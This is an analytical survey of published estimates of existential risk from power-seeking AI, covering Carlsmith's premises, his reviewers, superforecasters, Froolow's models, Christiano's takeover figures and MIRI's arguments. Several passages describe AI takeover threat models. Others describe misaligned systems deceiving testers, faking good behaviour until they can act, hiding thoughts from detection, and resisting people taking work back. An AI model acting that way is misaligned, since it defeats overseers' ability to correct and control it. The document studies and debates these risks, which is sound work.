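Garfinkel was much closer to Carlsmith on how people would behave. He largely agreed with the discussion of deployment, and the report's explanation of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his mind more than any other part. His low total therefore doesn't reflect much confidence in developers. He was surprised that it was so low, and wrote in a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have expected something closer to a couple of percent. He thought that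 multiplying so many premises might have biased the result downwards.

The philosopher David Thorstad has similar doubts but much more extreme numbers. His review asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence and put only 0.1 percent on premise 3. He has since developed the criticism in two papers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) examines mathematical results meant to make the case for power-seeking precise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. That conclusion gives a reason to doubt premise 3, but a failure to prove that systems will seek power does not justify 99.9 percent confidence that building safe ones won't be much harder.

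Thorstad's total also depends heavily on his scepticism about permanent disempowerment. If he adopted Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 3 and kept his other answers, his total would still be about 0.009 percent. Adopting Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 5 as well would raise it to 0.7 percent.

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, put 30 percent on premise 3 for a different reason. He suspects that people won't be able to build APS systems until they understand how an AI's goals and motivations work, so they would have the knowledge needed for safety by the time they could build them. He also doubts that developers will teach goals through anything as crude as training data. The anonymous engineer similarly suggested that making systems more capable might require better control over their decisions, but still put 80 percent on alignment being hard.

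If Wallace is wrong about this, he thinks trillion-dollar damage is 95 percent likely and that disempowerment is 75 percent likely to follow it. His total is low mainly because he gives APS systems only a 10 percent chance of being feasible by 2070. If they are feasible and in demand, his answers imply a 21 percent chance of disempowerment, compared with 10 percent for Carlsmith's. A reader who expects such systems sooner than Wallace did would therefore get a much higher risk estimate from his other answers than from Carlsmith's.

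### Whether people would respond in time

The AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both gave 75 percent for premise 3 and 90 percent for premise 4. They are pessimistic about both the technical problem and the response to it. Kokotajlo thought that much of the case for optimism depends on warning shots, and that useful ones could fail to occur for many reasons. He also doubted that civilisation would respond well. His answers multiply to 44 percent, but his stated total is 65 percent. In a comment on the collected reviews, he explained that he was more pessimistic than the product because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

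Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought Carlsmith's account of deployment relied too much on people rationally weighing costs and benefits, and too little on their biases. He also wanted warning shots to be a separate variable, which would have made the reviews easier to compare. An expert who expects no warnings and one who expects people to ignore warnings can give the same answer to premise 4, though only the second is criticising people's conduct.

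Aschenbrenner disagreed about the balance of power after deployment. He saw society as made up of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check, and gave China and Amazon as examples of powerful agents whose aims differ from humanity's. A misaligned APS system would appear in a world that already had many other advanced AI systems, including some specialised for cyber defence. If it started to cause havoc, governments could also cut off its computing power by having the navy stop chip shipments or by destroying its data centres with missiles. He thought disaster required either a sudden leap in one system's abilities or many systems deceiving people in the same way over a long period.

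Carlsmith answered with a comparison to chimpanzees, which have lost control of their future to humans even though humans compete fiercely with one another and no single human has taken over the world. Misaligned systems could similarly keep each other in check while people fell behind all of them. The systems also wouldn't need to conspire in order to fail together, because if nobody has found a way to align APS systems, every developer who builds one will build a misaligned one.

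This reply makes correction depend on solving alignment again. Without competitive aligned systems, people would have to rely on other advantages, such as control over chips or better cyber defence, and Carlsmith thought these would at best work for a time while misaligned systems kept improving. Aschenbrenner's 20 percent for disempowerment is easier to defend if that time is long enough for researchers to solve alignment. He suggested a similar scenario, in which a frightening failure leads to a moratorium and people use narrower systems to work on alignment in the meantime. Carlsmith thought a worldwide moratorium would be difficult to coordinate, and that few systems would be dangerous enough to provoke one yet too weak to disempower humanity.

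### Lifland's objection about many actors

Lifland thinks asking how a catastrophe would happen leads people to underestimate its probability. He compares AI to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for positions that make a win very likely. For AI, the equivalent is a world in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Major developers might reach it, for instance, by agreeing to slow down while using weaker, aligned AI systems to detect dangerous ones and help with research.

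Forecasters imagine different things when they think about avoiding catastrophe than when they think about reaching a safe state, though the two may sound like the same task. Someone who considers Carlsmith's premises tends to picture one system, or a small group of them, and ask whether it would take over. Preventing that may look quite feasible. But if the conditions that produced the system remain, another developer can try again, and people have to prevent a takeover every time.

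A small annual risk can add up to a large one. In an invented case where each year brings a 2 percent chance that somebody deploys a system that permanently disempowers humanity, the risk over 50 years is 64 percent. The eventual risk depends on how soon people reach a state that ends the danger. If they have a 5 percent chance of doing so in each year that passes without catastrophe, the eventual chance of catastrophe is about 29 percent. If they have a 10 percent chance, it is about 17 percent.

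Lifland thinks this can justify very high probabilities for some of the premises, even though forecasters avoid them because they feel overconfident. His point matters most when careful leaders have aligned their systems but reckless rivals have not. He also thinks the premises leave out some cases of poor judgement, such as people deploying systems that aren't even superficially attractive. Partly for this reason, he puts the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 percent, compared with 30 percent for Carlsmith's scenario.

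Carlsmith agreed that his report could have said more about the need to reach a state where no actor deploys such systems. But he thought an estimate of good outcomes would be too broad, because it would have to cover the misuse of aligned AI, disappointing futures without any obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that some of these were outside the report's scope, but replied that even a forecaster interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states of the world are stable enough to prevent them.

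### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that organises them, asked a group of them, both AI experts and non-experts, to review Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The forecasters first gave their probabilities individually. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's final forecasts.

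| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplied together, their medians give a 42 percent chance that the systems are feasible, in demand and hard to align, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. But if all three premises hold, their medians imply only a 0.5 percent chance of existential catastrophe, against about 25 percent for Carlsmith. Their optimism therefore comes from expecting the world to avoid the largest failures or recover from them, rather than from confidence in alignment research.

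A 25 percent chance of trillion-dollar damage could mean that developers hold back, that tests catch dangerous systems, or that the systems are too limited to do so much harm. Readers can't tell which from the number alone. The drop to 5 percent at premise 5 is easier to interpret because serious failures have already happened by then. It requires confidence that people would respond effectively, or that even a misaligned system would struggle to defeat everyone.

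Premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, also accounts for some of the gap, though it has little to do with alignment or deployment. Carlsmith considers it largely an ethical question, so he is less willing to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40 percent with his 95 percent would raise the product of their medians from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

That product is well below the 1 percent that the superforecasters gave as their total. One possible explanation is the multiple-stage fallacy, which the survey asked them about. Another is that the product of several medians can be much lower than the median forecaster's own product. For example, if one forecaster gives two premises 90 and 10 percent, a second gives them 10 and 90, and a third gives them 10 and 10, their products are 9, 9 and 1 percent, so the median product is 9 percent. But the median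 for each premise is 10 percent, and the product of those medians is only 1 percent. This happens when people agree that disaster is unlikely but disagree about which step will prevent it, as Garfinkel and the anonymous engineer do.

The superforecasters also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They gave it a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6 percent chance of out-of-control AGI causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4 percent risk from AGI that arrives by 2070. This is higher than the 1 percent they gave for Carlsmith's argument, but it counts catastrophes up to 2200 instead of 2070. Carlsmith questioned whether the different definitions could justify giving AGI a 40 percent chance by 2070 and APS systems an 80 percent chance.

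He lowered his estimate a little in response. The written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how much weight to give superforecasters on questions this far in the future, where their record is less proven. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his.

### Froolow's ranges for each premise

The health economist Froolow thinks single numbers for each premise hide the most important feature of the problem, which is how uncertain people are about the premises. For a 2022 essay contest, Froolow surveyed 42 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but had no 2070 deadline, and separated out-of-control AI from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.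 The respondents came from communities that already take AI risk seriously, so they don't represent AI researchers or the public.

Froolow's computer model picks one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplies the answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. Each run represents a possible world with its own level of risk. Just over half of the worlds had a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent of them had a risk of 50 percent or more. The headline figure of 1.6 percent comes from the geometric mean of the worlds' odds. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had earlier used the same method to study why people see no sign of alien civilisations.

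Low-risk worlds are common because a single low answer can make the whole product low, and no later answer can raise it. Four answers of 60 percent followed by one of 10 percent give about 1 percent, even if the sixth answer is 100 percent.

But the 1.6 percent is a poor guide to the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 1 percent risk or one with a 29 percent risk. If we don't know which, we should put the risk at 15 percent, the ordinary average, while the geometric mean of the odds gives only 6 percent. The ordinary average of Froolow's simulated worlds was also around 15 percent, close to the estimate of the fund that ran the contest. Froolow accepts that people can dispute which average to use, and considers the spread of possible worlds more important than any single figure.

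Another problem is that the method mixes answers from people whose reasoning doesn't fit together. Combining Garfinkel's 15 percent for premise 3 with the anonymous engineer's 10 percent for premise 4 gives a joint figure of 1.5 percent, while combining the engineer's 80 percent with Garfinkel's 50 gives 40 percent. Neither reviewer holds either view, and the average over all four combinations is 14 percent, although each reviewer's own answers give about 8. When the same people are pessimistic about every premise, as Kokotajlo and Lifland are, mixing their answers with other people's lowers the average instead. Froolow acknowledges that the method works badly when answers to different premises are correlated.

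The experts in Froolow's survey put the chance that people would be unable to contain a misbehaving AI at about 3 in 4, while the other respondents put it at roughly even. This disagreement explained almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals. In the essay's main analysis, containment was also the most informative of Carlsmith's steps for telling low-risk worlds from high-risk ones, although the conclusion gives that role to the difficulty of alignment. If the main analysis is right, research on how well people could stop a misaligned system would do more to settle how large the risk is than further debate about whether alignment is hard.

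### A race between alignment and catastrophe

A later model by Froolow accounts for when events happen. In Carlsmith's argument, alignment is either hard or not, but a problem that is hard in 2040 may have a solution by 2060. Using dates from the same survey, Froolow's model draws a time for an out-of-control AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, and other disasters, such as an asteroid impact or a permanent totalitarian government. It then records which comes first. This lowers the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

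The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. About a fifth of the respondents still expected a solution before the catastrophe. The dates were spread widely, so the medians alone don't show how likely a solution is to arrive in time. In an invented example, the possible dates for catastrophe are 2040, 2055 and 2080, and those for a solution are 2045, 2060 and 2070. The median catastrophe comes five years before the median solution, but the solution comes first in four of the nine possible pairings.

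The model's risk estimate roughly halved when Froolow moved the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070, because researchers had longer to find a solution. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 50 percent if APS systems arrive by 2035, partly because there would have been so little time for alignment research. Even a 10 percent chance of such an early arrival would then be enough to produce Carlsmith's full 5 percent.

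There are several reasons not to rely on the 6.7 percent. Part of the reduction occurs because other disasters happen first, which is not reassuring. Research may be limited by money or expertise rather than time, and alignment may improve gradually instead of being solved on one date, as Froolow notes. The model may also double count research time. A respondent who said that alignment would probably be manageable may already have allowed for decades of future research, which the model then counts again.

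The division of risk depends most on what a model assumes will happen after somebody solves alignment. Froolow's model then reduces the danger of out-of-control AI to zero, as if every developer would adopt the solution immediately and at no cost. Lifland's objection applies here, since a careless developer could still release a misaligned system the following year. Froolow also tried a version in which a reliable test for misalignment could avert the danger if it arrived before anyone exposed an AI to high-stakes situations, because governments might then ban unsafe systems. This lowered the estimated risk considerably, but it assumes that governments would act on the test.

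## Christiano's breakdown of takeover and other bad outcomes

Carlsmith and his reviewers estimated how likely each step towards one kind of catastrophe was, while the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has estimated how likely several kinds are. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center.

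Christiano published his list of probabilities in April 2023, mainly to clear up confusion about figures he had quoted on a podcast. Al-Sibai reported in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* that Christiano had said on the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI takeover with many or most people dead.

### The 2023 figures

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reprints the list and draws it as a diagram. Its main figures form a tree:

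- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI: 46%
  - AI takeover: 22%
    - by systems that humans build: 15%
    - by smarter systems that those systems go on to build: 7%
  - Most people die without a takeover: 9%
  - Other irreversible mistakes: 15%

"Powerful" here means capable enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano puts only 11 percent on most people dying because of a takeover in those ten years. He thinks many people could survive a takeover because AI systems may care about humans at least a little. Adding the 9 percent for other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, gives a 20 percent chance that most people die. That 20 percent overlaps with the 22 percent for takeover, so the two can't be added.

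Just over half of the total, 24 of the 46 points, does not involve takeover. The "other mistakes" include people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. In a 2021 interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Christiano explained that people are still working out what they want and how to live together, and that AI will change how they think and talk about it. He worried that a society that makes a mistake in this process may end up content with the result, so nobody would notice the mistake and try again.

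The remaining 54 percent includes bad futures as well as good ones. One reader of the diagram imagined a dictator who uses AI to stay in power for a thousand years before losing it. That future would be terrible but not irreversible, so it would fall outside the 46 percent.

Christiano warns that his numbers have only half a significant figure. He says he might give 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Moving two points from other disasters to takeover would make takeover the larger part, so the figures show only that takeover makes up about half of the bad outcomes. He considers only his 15 percent estimate for takeover by human-built systems to be related to his job, and he advises readers not to defer even to that.

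### Why the tree doesn't divide alignment from deployment

The tree sorts bad futures by outcome rather than by cause, so it does not separate unsolved alignment from reckless deployment. The 15 percent for human-built systems includes cases where a careful developer's system deceived its testers and cases where a careless developer skipped the tests. Like Carlsmith's premise 3, it also combines worlds where nobody can align a system with worlds where some developers ignore a good method.

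The 7 percent is even harder to classify. It covers cases where the AI systems people built did not take over, so people's methods worked well enough at first, but those systems then built smarter ones that did. The cause could be a technical problem that the first systems failed to solve, or people's decision to let those systems design their successors.

Misuse accounts for some of the other 24 points, such as a ruler using obedient AI to create a permanent dystopia. Other disasters, such as an unwise commitment, could involve neither misuse nor misalignment. Christiano doubts that all of these disasters should count as AI risks. He expects AI to compress much of history into a few years, and compares blaming AI for a war in that period to calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution.

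The tree gives a rough idea of what perfect alignment would achieve. If takeover became impossible, the worlds saved from it would still face the other dangers, so the total risk, now 46 percent, would stay above 24 percent. Those dangers account for 24 of the 78 percentage points outside takeover, or 31 percent. If they were just as likely in the worlds saved from takeover, the total would also be 31 percent. Preventing every takeover would then remove only a third of the risk, although takeover makes up almost half of it.

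### Takeover with and without effort

Christiano's replies to readers include a comparison closer to the split between alignment and deployment. One commenter proposed separate estimates for the chance of disaster if society makes no effective response and the chance that society responds well enough. The commenter put the first at 95 percent or more, based on an intuition that powerful AI is somewhat easier to build than to align. They gave no number for the second, but the world's handling of COVID and the race between AI companies had made them pessimistic.

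Christiano replied that he would put takeover at perhaps 50 percent with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22 percent given realistic efforts. He then corrected himself. The 50 percent was for takeover by systems that humans build, so the matching figure was 15 percent. He therefore expected effort to remove about 35 of 50 points, or 70 percent of the risk. This can be written as

15% = 50% × 30%,

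where 50 percent is the chance of takeover if nobody tries to prevent it, and 30 percent is the chance that realistic efforts fail in a case where they are needed. (This assumes that the efforts never cause a takeover themselves.)

These factors do not correspond to the technical failure step and the deployment step, because "effort" includes both research that makes systems safer and restraint in using unsafe ones. In an invented example, research alone would lower the risk from 50 to 20 percent, restraint alone would lower it to 45, and the two together would lower it to 15. Research then accounts for 30 of the 35 points and restraint for 5, whichever is counted first. If the numbers for research and restraint were swapped, restraint would account for 30 points, and Christiano's two figures are consistent with either case.

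A reader asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would be if every alignment researcher quit the next day. He replied that his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way. Most of the 35 points must therefore come from something else, which could be later research, ordinary engineering by AI companies, or restraint. Some of it was probably effort he expected but had not yet seen. In Bergal's *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (2019), he argued that people not yet worried about AI might well become worried as it approached human level.

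It is also unclear what "no effort" means. Christiano found it hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation. When he first gave the 50 percent, he assumed that companies would still try to make good products and that some of their staff and leaders would be concerned about safety. He also assumed that police and armies would use AI to enforce existing laws and win wars, but that governments would pass no major new laws against AI. His corrected version, "no effort to avoid takeover", seems to rule out more than his first version did. But a company that trains an assistant to follow instructions because customers want that may prevent a takeover without trying to.

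Christiano's estimate also depends on the period considered. If nobody made any effort for the indefinite future, he would put eventual takeover at 80 to 90 percent, provided nothing else went wrong first. He doubted that a world with no effort at all was a fully coherent scenario. In his later estimates, Greenblatt avoids part of this problem by describing five levels of effort instead of two.

### Whether 50 and 95 percent answer the same question

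The gap between 50 and 95 percent looks like a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Christiano treated it partly that way, and said that someone confident that the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures. If effort still fails 30 percent of the time, replacing his 50 percent with 95 nearly doubles the risk, from 15 to 28.5 percent. But effort would probably fail more often against a harder problem. If it failed 80 percent of the time, the risk would be 76 percent.

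The commenter then explained that the 95 percent was conditional on people's efforts being insufficient for the danger they faced, not on people making no effort. Insufficient measures lead to disaster almost by definition, unless people are lucky.

Christiano's estimate of about 50 percent and the commenter's of about 95 percent could be compatible, even though the two did disagree about how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment is easy in half of all possible worlds, where companies solve it in the normal course of making a working product, and takeover is nearly certain in the other half unless people make a special effort. Someone who believes this would put the risk of takeover at about 50 percent if nobody makes a special effort, as Christiano did. They would put it at about 95 percent in worlds where the measures are insufficient, as the commenter did, because that condition excludes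 all the easy worlds.

In the commenter's version, the response society needs also depends on technical facts. If a small team working in secret could reach superintelligence within months on a few chips, only a massive intervention would be enough. If getting there takes years and enormous data centres, much milder measures might work.

Christiano said he had very little idea how serious the problem would be. He didn't know whether systems would learn to behave well only to deceive their trainers, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, or how much useful intellectual work AI would do before it could take over. He had little sympathy for people who were confident that the risk would be hard to fix, as Yudkowsky is, or that it would be easy. His 50 percent estimate therefore mostly reflects ignorance, and good evidence on any of these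 questions could change it a lot.

### Lowering the cost of alignment and paying it

Christiano had separated technical work from people's conduct more clearly four years before he published the probabilities. *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) shares the overview of his talk "Current Work in AI Alignment", which splits making AI go well into three parts: making systems competent, aligning them so that they are trying to do what people want, and coping with AI's effects on the world. The talk then divides alignment into reducing the alignment tax (the extra burden of making a system safe) and getting people to accept that burden.

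In this scheme, a developer builds the safe version of a system if it is willing and able to pay the tax. Suppose the safe version costs 30 percent more and the developer will pay only 10 percent more. Researchers could solve this by cutting the extra cost to 8 percent, or a government could introduce liability rules that make the developer willing to pay 35 percent more. If no safe version exists, the only way to pay the tax is to go without the system.

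Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Google DeepMind paper described earlier, commented under the post that policy work appears twice in the scheme, since some of it helps people pay the alignment tax and some helps society cope with AI's effects. He said better coordination can do both, and gave the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose release raised fears of misuse. Those fears gave researchers time to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, and also led them to coordinate on when not to release a model.

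The scheme roughly matches the 2023 tree, with takeover under alignment and most of the other 24 percentage points under coping with effects. It also separates research from conduct, which the tree does not. But Christiano attached no probabilities to the scheme, so it can't show how much of the 15 percent comes from a high tax and how much from unwillingness to pay it.

In his interview with Filan, Christiano suggests why people might not make that sacrifice. Once AI is by far the most efficient way to get work done, opting out becomes a hard coordination problem, as with Carlsmith's chimpanzees. People may also be unable to take work back after handing it to AI. In a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI workers, AI systems inclined to resist could stop them. Christiano's usual picture of failure involves little open conflict. People understand less and less of what is going on,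 like a very rich man who gives his subordinates orders and finds that nothing ever happens.

In this picture, deployment happens through thousands of decisions that each seem reasonable to the people making them. There may be no single decision to deploy a dangerous system, and nobody who is obviously reckless.

### Christiano's figures in 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That month, he estimated a 4 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15 percent chance within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. Two months later, he gave a public lecture series in Toronto, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that takeover would be "something like a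 coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, but calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

The coin flip resembles the 50 percent figure from 2023 and is ambiguous in the same way. Building AI quickly means giving up restraint, while building it in the easiest way also means skipping technical safety work. This time he gave no number for realistic policy and stressed that no quantitative model could supply one, so it is impossible to calculate whether he still expects effort to remove 70 percent of the risk.

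He also said in an interview that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported this as about 10 percent, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, read it as more than 10 percent. The remark is less precise than either reading. Measured by ratios, the halfway point between 1 and 10 percent is about 3 percent, so the remark also fits his September estimate of 4 percent, and he may not have raised it.

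He clearly expects very powerful AI sooner than he once did. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave it a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040. By November 2026 he saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Infobae reports that over the previous two months he had also raised his probability of sustained acceleration in AI progress from one half to about two thirds. A forecaster who expects powerful AI sooner will give a higher risk for the next three years even if alignment looks no harder than before. An earlier arrival can also raise the overall risk, as in Froolow's later model.

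Christiano is now fairly pessimistic about the technical side. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*. He puts his own centre's chance of success closer to 10 than to 50 percent, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano – We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* that he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

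That doesn't make overall technical failure more likely than not. Three independent approaches with a 40 percent chance each would give a 78 percent chance that at least one works. Real approaches are probably not independent, since a system good enough at deception might defeat all of them. Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution while rapidly improving one another, which would require people to trust research they can barely follow.

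Christiano advises developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If a rival state steals a dangerous system, the developer that built it can no longer make the world safer by waiting. He thinks security at the leading companies is too weak to rule out such a theft, so waiting may not work even for a developer that is willing to do it.

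## Yudkowsky, Soares and the MIRI estimates

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is far more pessimistic than Christiano or most of Carlsmith's reviewers. MIRI has worked on the dangers of artificial superintelligence for over two decades, and its early work helped found the field of AI alignment. Its best-known members are Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, who together wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

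MIRI's position statement, *The Problem*, puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This figure is conditional, like Christiano's 50 percent for takeover if nobody tries to avoid it, so it isn't comparable with his 22 percent, which allows for realistic efforts. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional and doesn't indicate how likely it is that somebody will build superintelligence.

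### Why MIRI expects alignment to fail

Yudkowsky set out the technical case in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that MIRI now publishes in revised form. He lists dozens of difficulties, but his core argument is that training does not determine a system's goals, methods that work on weak systems fail on strong ones, and nobody can try again if the first critical attempt fails.

Developers choose a loss function, a numerical measure of error, and an automatic training process adjusts the numbers inside the AI system until the error is low, so nobody writes the system's behaviour line by line. *Resources for Chapter 2*, the online supplement to the book's chapter "Grown, Not Crafted", argues that such systems violate many assumptions people make about human inventions. The training process measures only outward behaviour, so it can't distinguish a system that shares its developers' aims from one that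 behaves well for some other reason.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only genes that spread, but people invented contraception and don't try to have as many descendants as possible. MIRI adds that people's taste for sweet and fatty food was a reliable guide to good nutrition until they learned to make junk food. Carlsmith finds the comparison weak because developers, unlike evolution, will be trying to prevent this outcome.

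*AGI Ruin* also gives a reason why abilities should be easier to train than goals. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but if a system with the wrong goal behaves well throughout training, there is no error to correct. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", meaning that a system's skills will carry over to new situations when its good behaviour does not.

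Developers also have to train a system while its failures are still harmless, and hope that the results last as it becomes more powerful, because they can't let a lethally dangerous system act and then penalise it when it kills people. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only later. A system has no reason to fake good behaviour, for example, until it is clever enough to understand its situation. If faking appears about midway in the order in which alignment problems arise, around half of them will first appear after developers can no longer trust what they see. Penalising harmful thoughts detected inside the system would partly teach it to have thoughts that are harder to detect.

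MIRI compares safety testing to trying to find out whether someone would abuse power in real life by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is also weak because it depends on people's ratings, and people won't be able to judge plans they don't understand.

Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the danger to having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time that a system is powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts, and that with a textbook from a century in the future they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

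Yudkowsky would accept a system that could perform some enormously valuable task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. His pessimism is mostly about how much time and how many attempts researchers will get, which both depend partly on how people behave.

### Christiano's disagreements

Christiano answered the essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that there will be a first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that researchers can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, as in ordinary research and development.

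*AGI Ruin* does say that people can gather all sorts of information from systems too weak to kill them. Yudkowsky has since made the same point with historical examples, such as the Maginot Line and the Mars Observer, a spacecraft that failed after vapour built up undetected for 11 months. The people responsible knew a great deal about defence and spaceflight, but couldn't try again when their plans failed.

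The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers will learn enough. Suppose there are twenty separate problems, any of which would be fatal, and researchers have a 95 percent chance of solving each one in advance. They would learn a lot, but would have only a 36 percent chance of solving all twenty. If the chance for each is 99 percent, the chance of solving all twenty rises to 82 percent. Christiano's argument from ordinary research is a good reason to expect progress on most problems, but by itself it doesn't show which of these situations researchers will be in.

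The two also disagree about what an aligned system would have to do. Yudkowsky thinks that aligning a weak system isn't enough, because a less careful developer will soon build a stronger one. The first developer would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a task that prevents everyone else from building a misaligned system. His standard example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He uses it to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be, not as a recommendation. Anything that powerful would be extremely dangerous if its goals were even slightly wrong.

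Christiano considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned systems could lower the risk in less dramatic ways, by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking opportunities that a misaligned system could have used to grow. This work could delay the point at which an alignment failure becomes fatal, though not indefinitely.

In Yudkowsky's account, the technical problem is harder because other developers can't all be relied on to wait. If they could, nobody would need an AI strong enough to stop them, and researchers could take their time with weaker ones. He also doubts that discovering a system was planning to kill people would help much. If DeepMind refused to run it, he writes, Facebook's AI laboratory could still destroy the world two years later.

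### Soares's numbers

*Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (Soares, 2021) is the clearest evidence that MIRI does not attribute the risk to the technical problem alone. In it, Soares gives his own probabilities for the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument. The last column of the table is a calculation of what his total would be if he used Carlsmith's probability for the premise in that row and kept his own for the other two.

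| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's total with Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 85% | 59% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% | 28% |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 16% |
| Total | 5% | 77% | – |

The third premise makes the most difference. It assumes misaligned systems are already in use, so it depends on how powerful they are and whether people can stop them.

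Soares's estimates imply a 23 percent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe, and 15 of those percentage points come from the possibility that APS systems aren't feasible by 2070. If they are feasible by then, his answers imply a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent for Carlsmith. Soares would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

He also gave quick answers to the original six premises: 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent. They multiply to 69 percent, 8 points below his first total of 77 percent, and he took the difference as a sign that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy himself. He thinks even 77 percent is probably too low because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe, mainly cases where a misaligned system gets out without anyone having decided to deploy it.

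### An incompetent response

The 95 percent for the second premise covers two conditions: that alignment is technically difficult and that unsafe systems are attractive to deploy. Soares suspects that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about the second condition. He doesn't think a system needs to look very safe before someone uses it, because developers will feel cornered and be under strong pressure to persuade themselves that all is well.

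He gives three examples of what he expects. In one, a system draws up plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until the plans no longer show up in their tests, ignoring warnings that this only hides the problem. In another, employees point out clear signs of misalignment but have too little influence to stop the project. In the last, a government has copied an unsafe system and is already using it recklessly, so the original developer decides that its own deployment is the lesser risk. The first example is a misjudged deployment, the last is a knowing one, and the second could be either, depending on whether the managers believe their staff.

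Soares expects the world to resemble *Catch-22*, a war novel in which everyone blunders, rather than *Saving Private Ryan*, a film in which soldiers carry out a clear mission honourably. He cites the 2016 elections and the response to the coronavirus as evidence.

Carlsmith found the example of the copied system easy to imagine. But he thought leaders who literally saw an AI planning to kill everyone would do much more than retrain it, though he was less sure about subtler signs. He also pointed out that some kinds of incompetence make people safer. People are often suspicious of unfamiliar technology and overreact to small accidents, as they have with nuclear power and self-driving cars.

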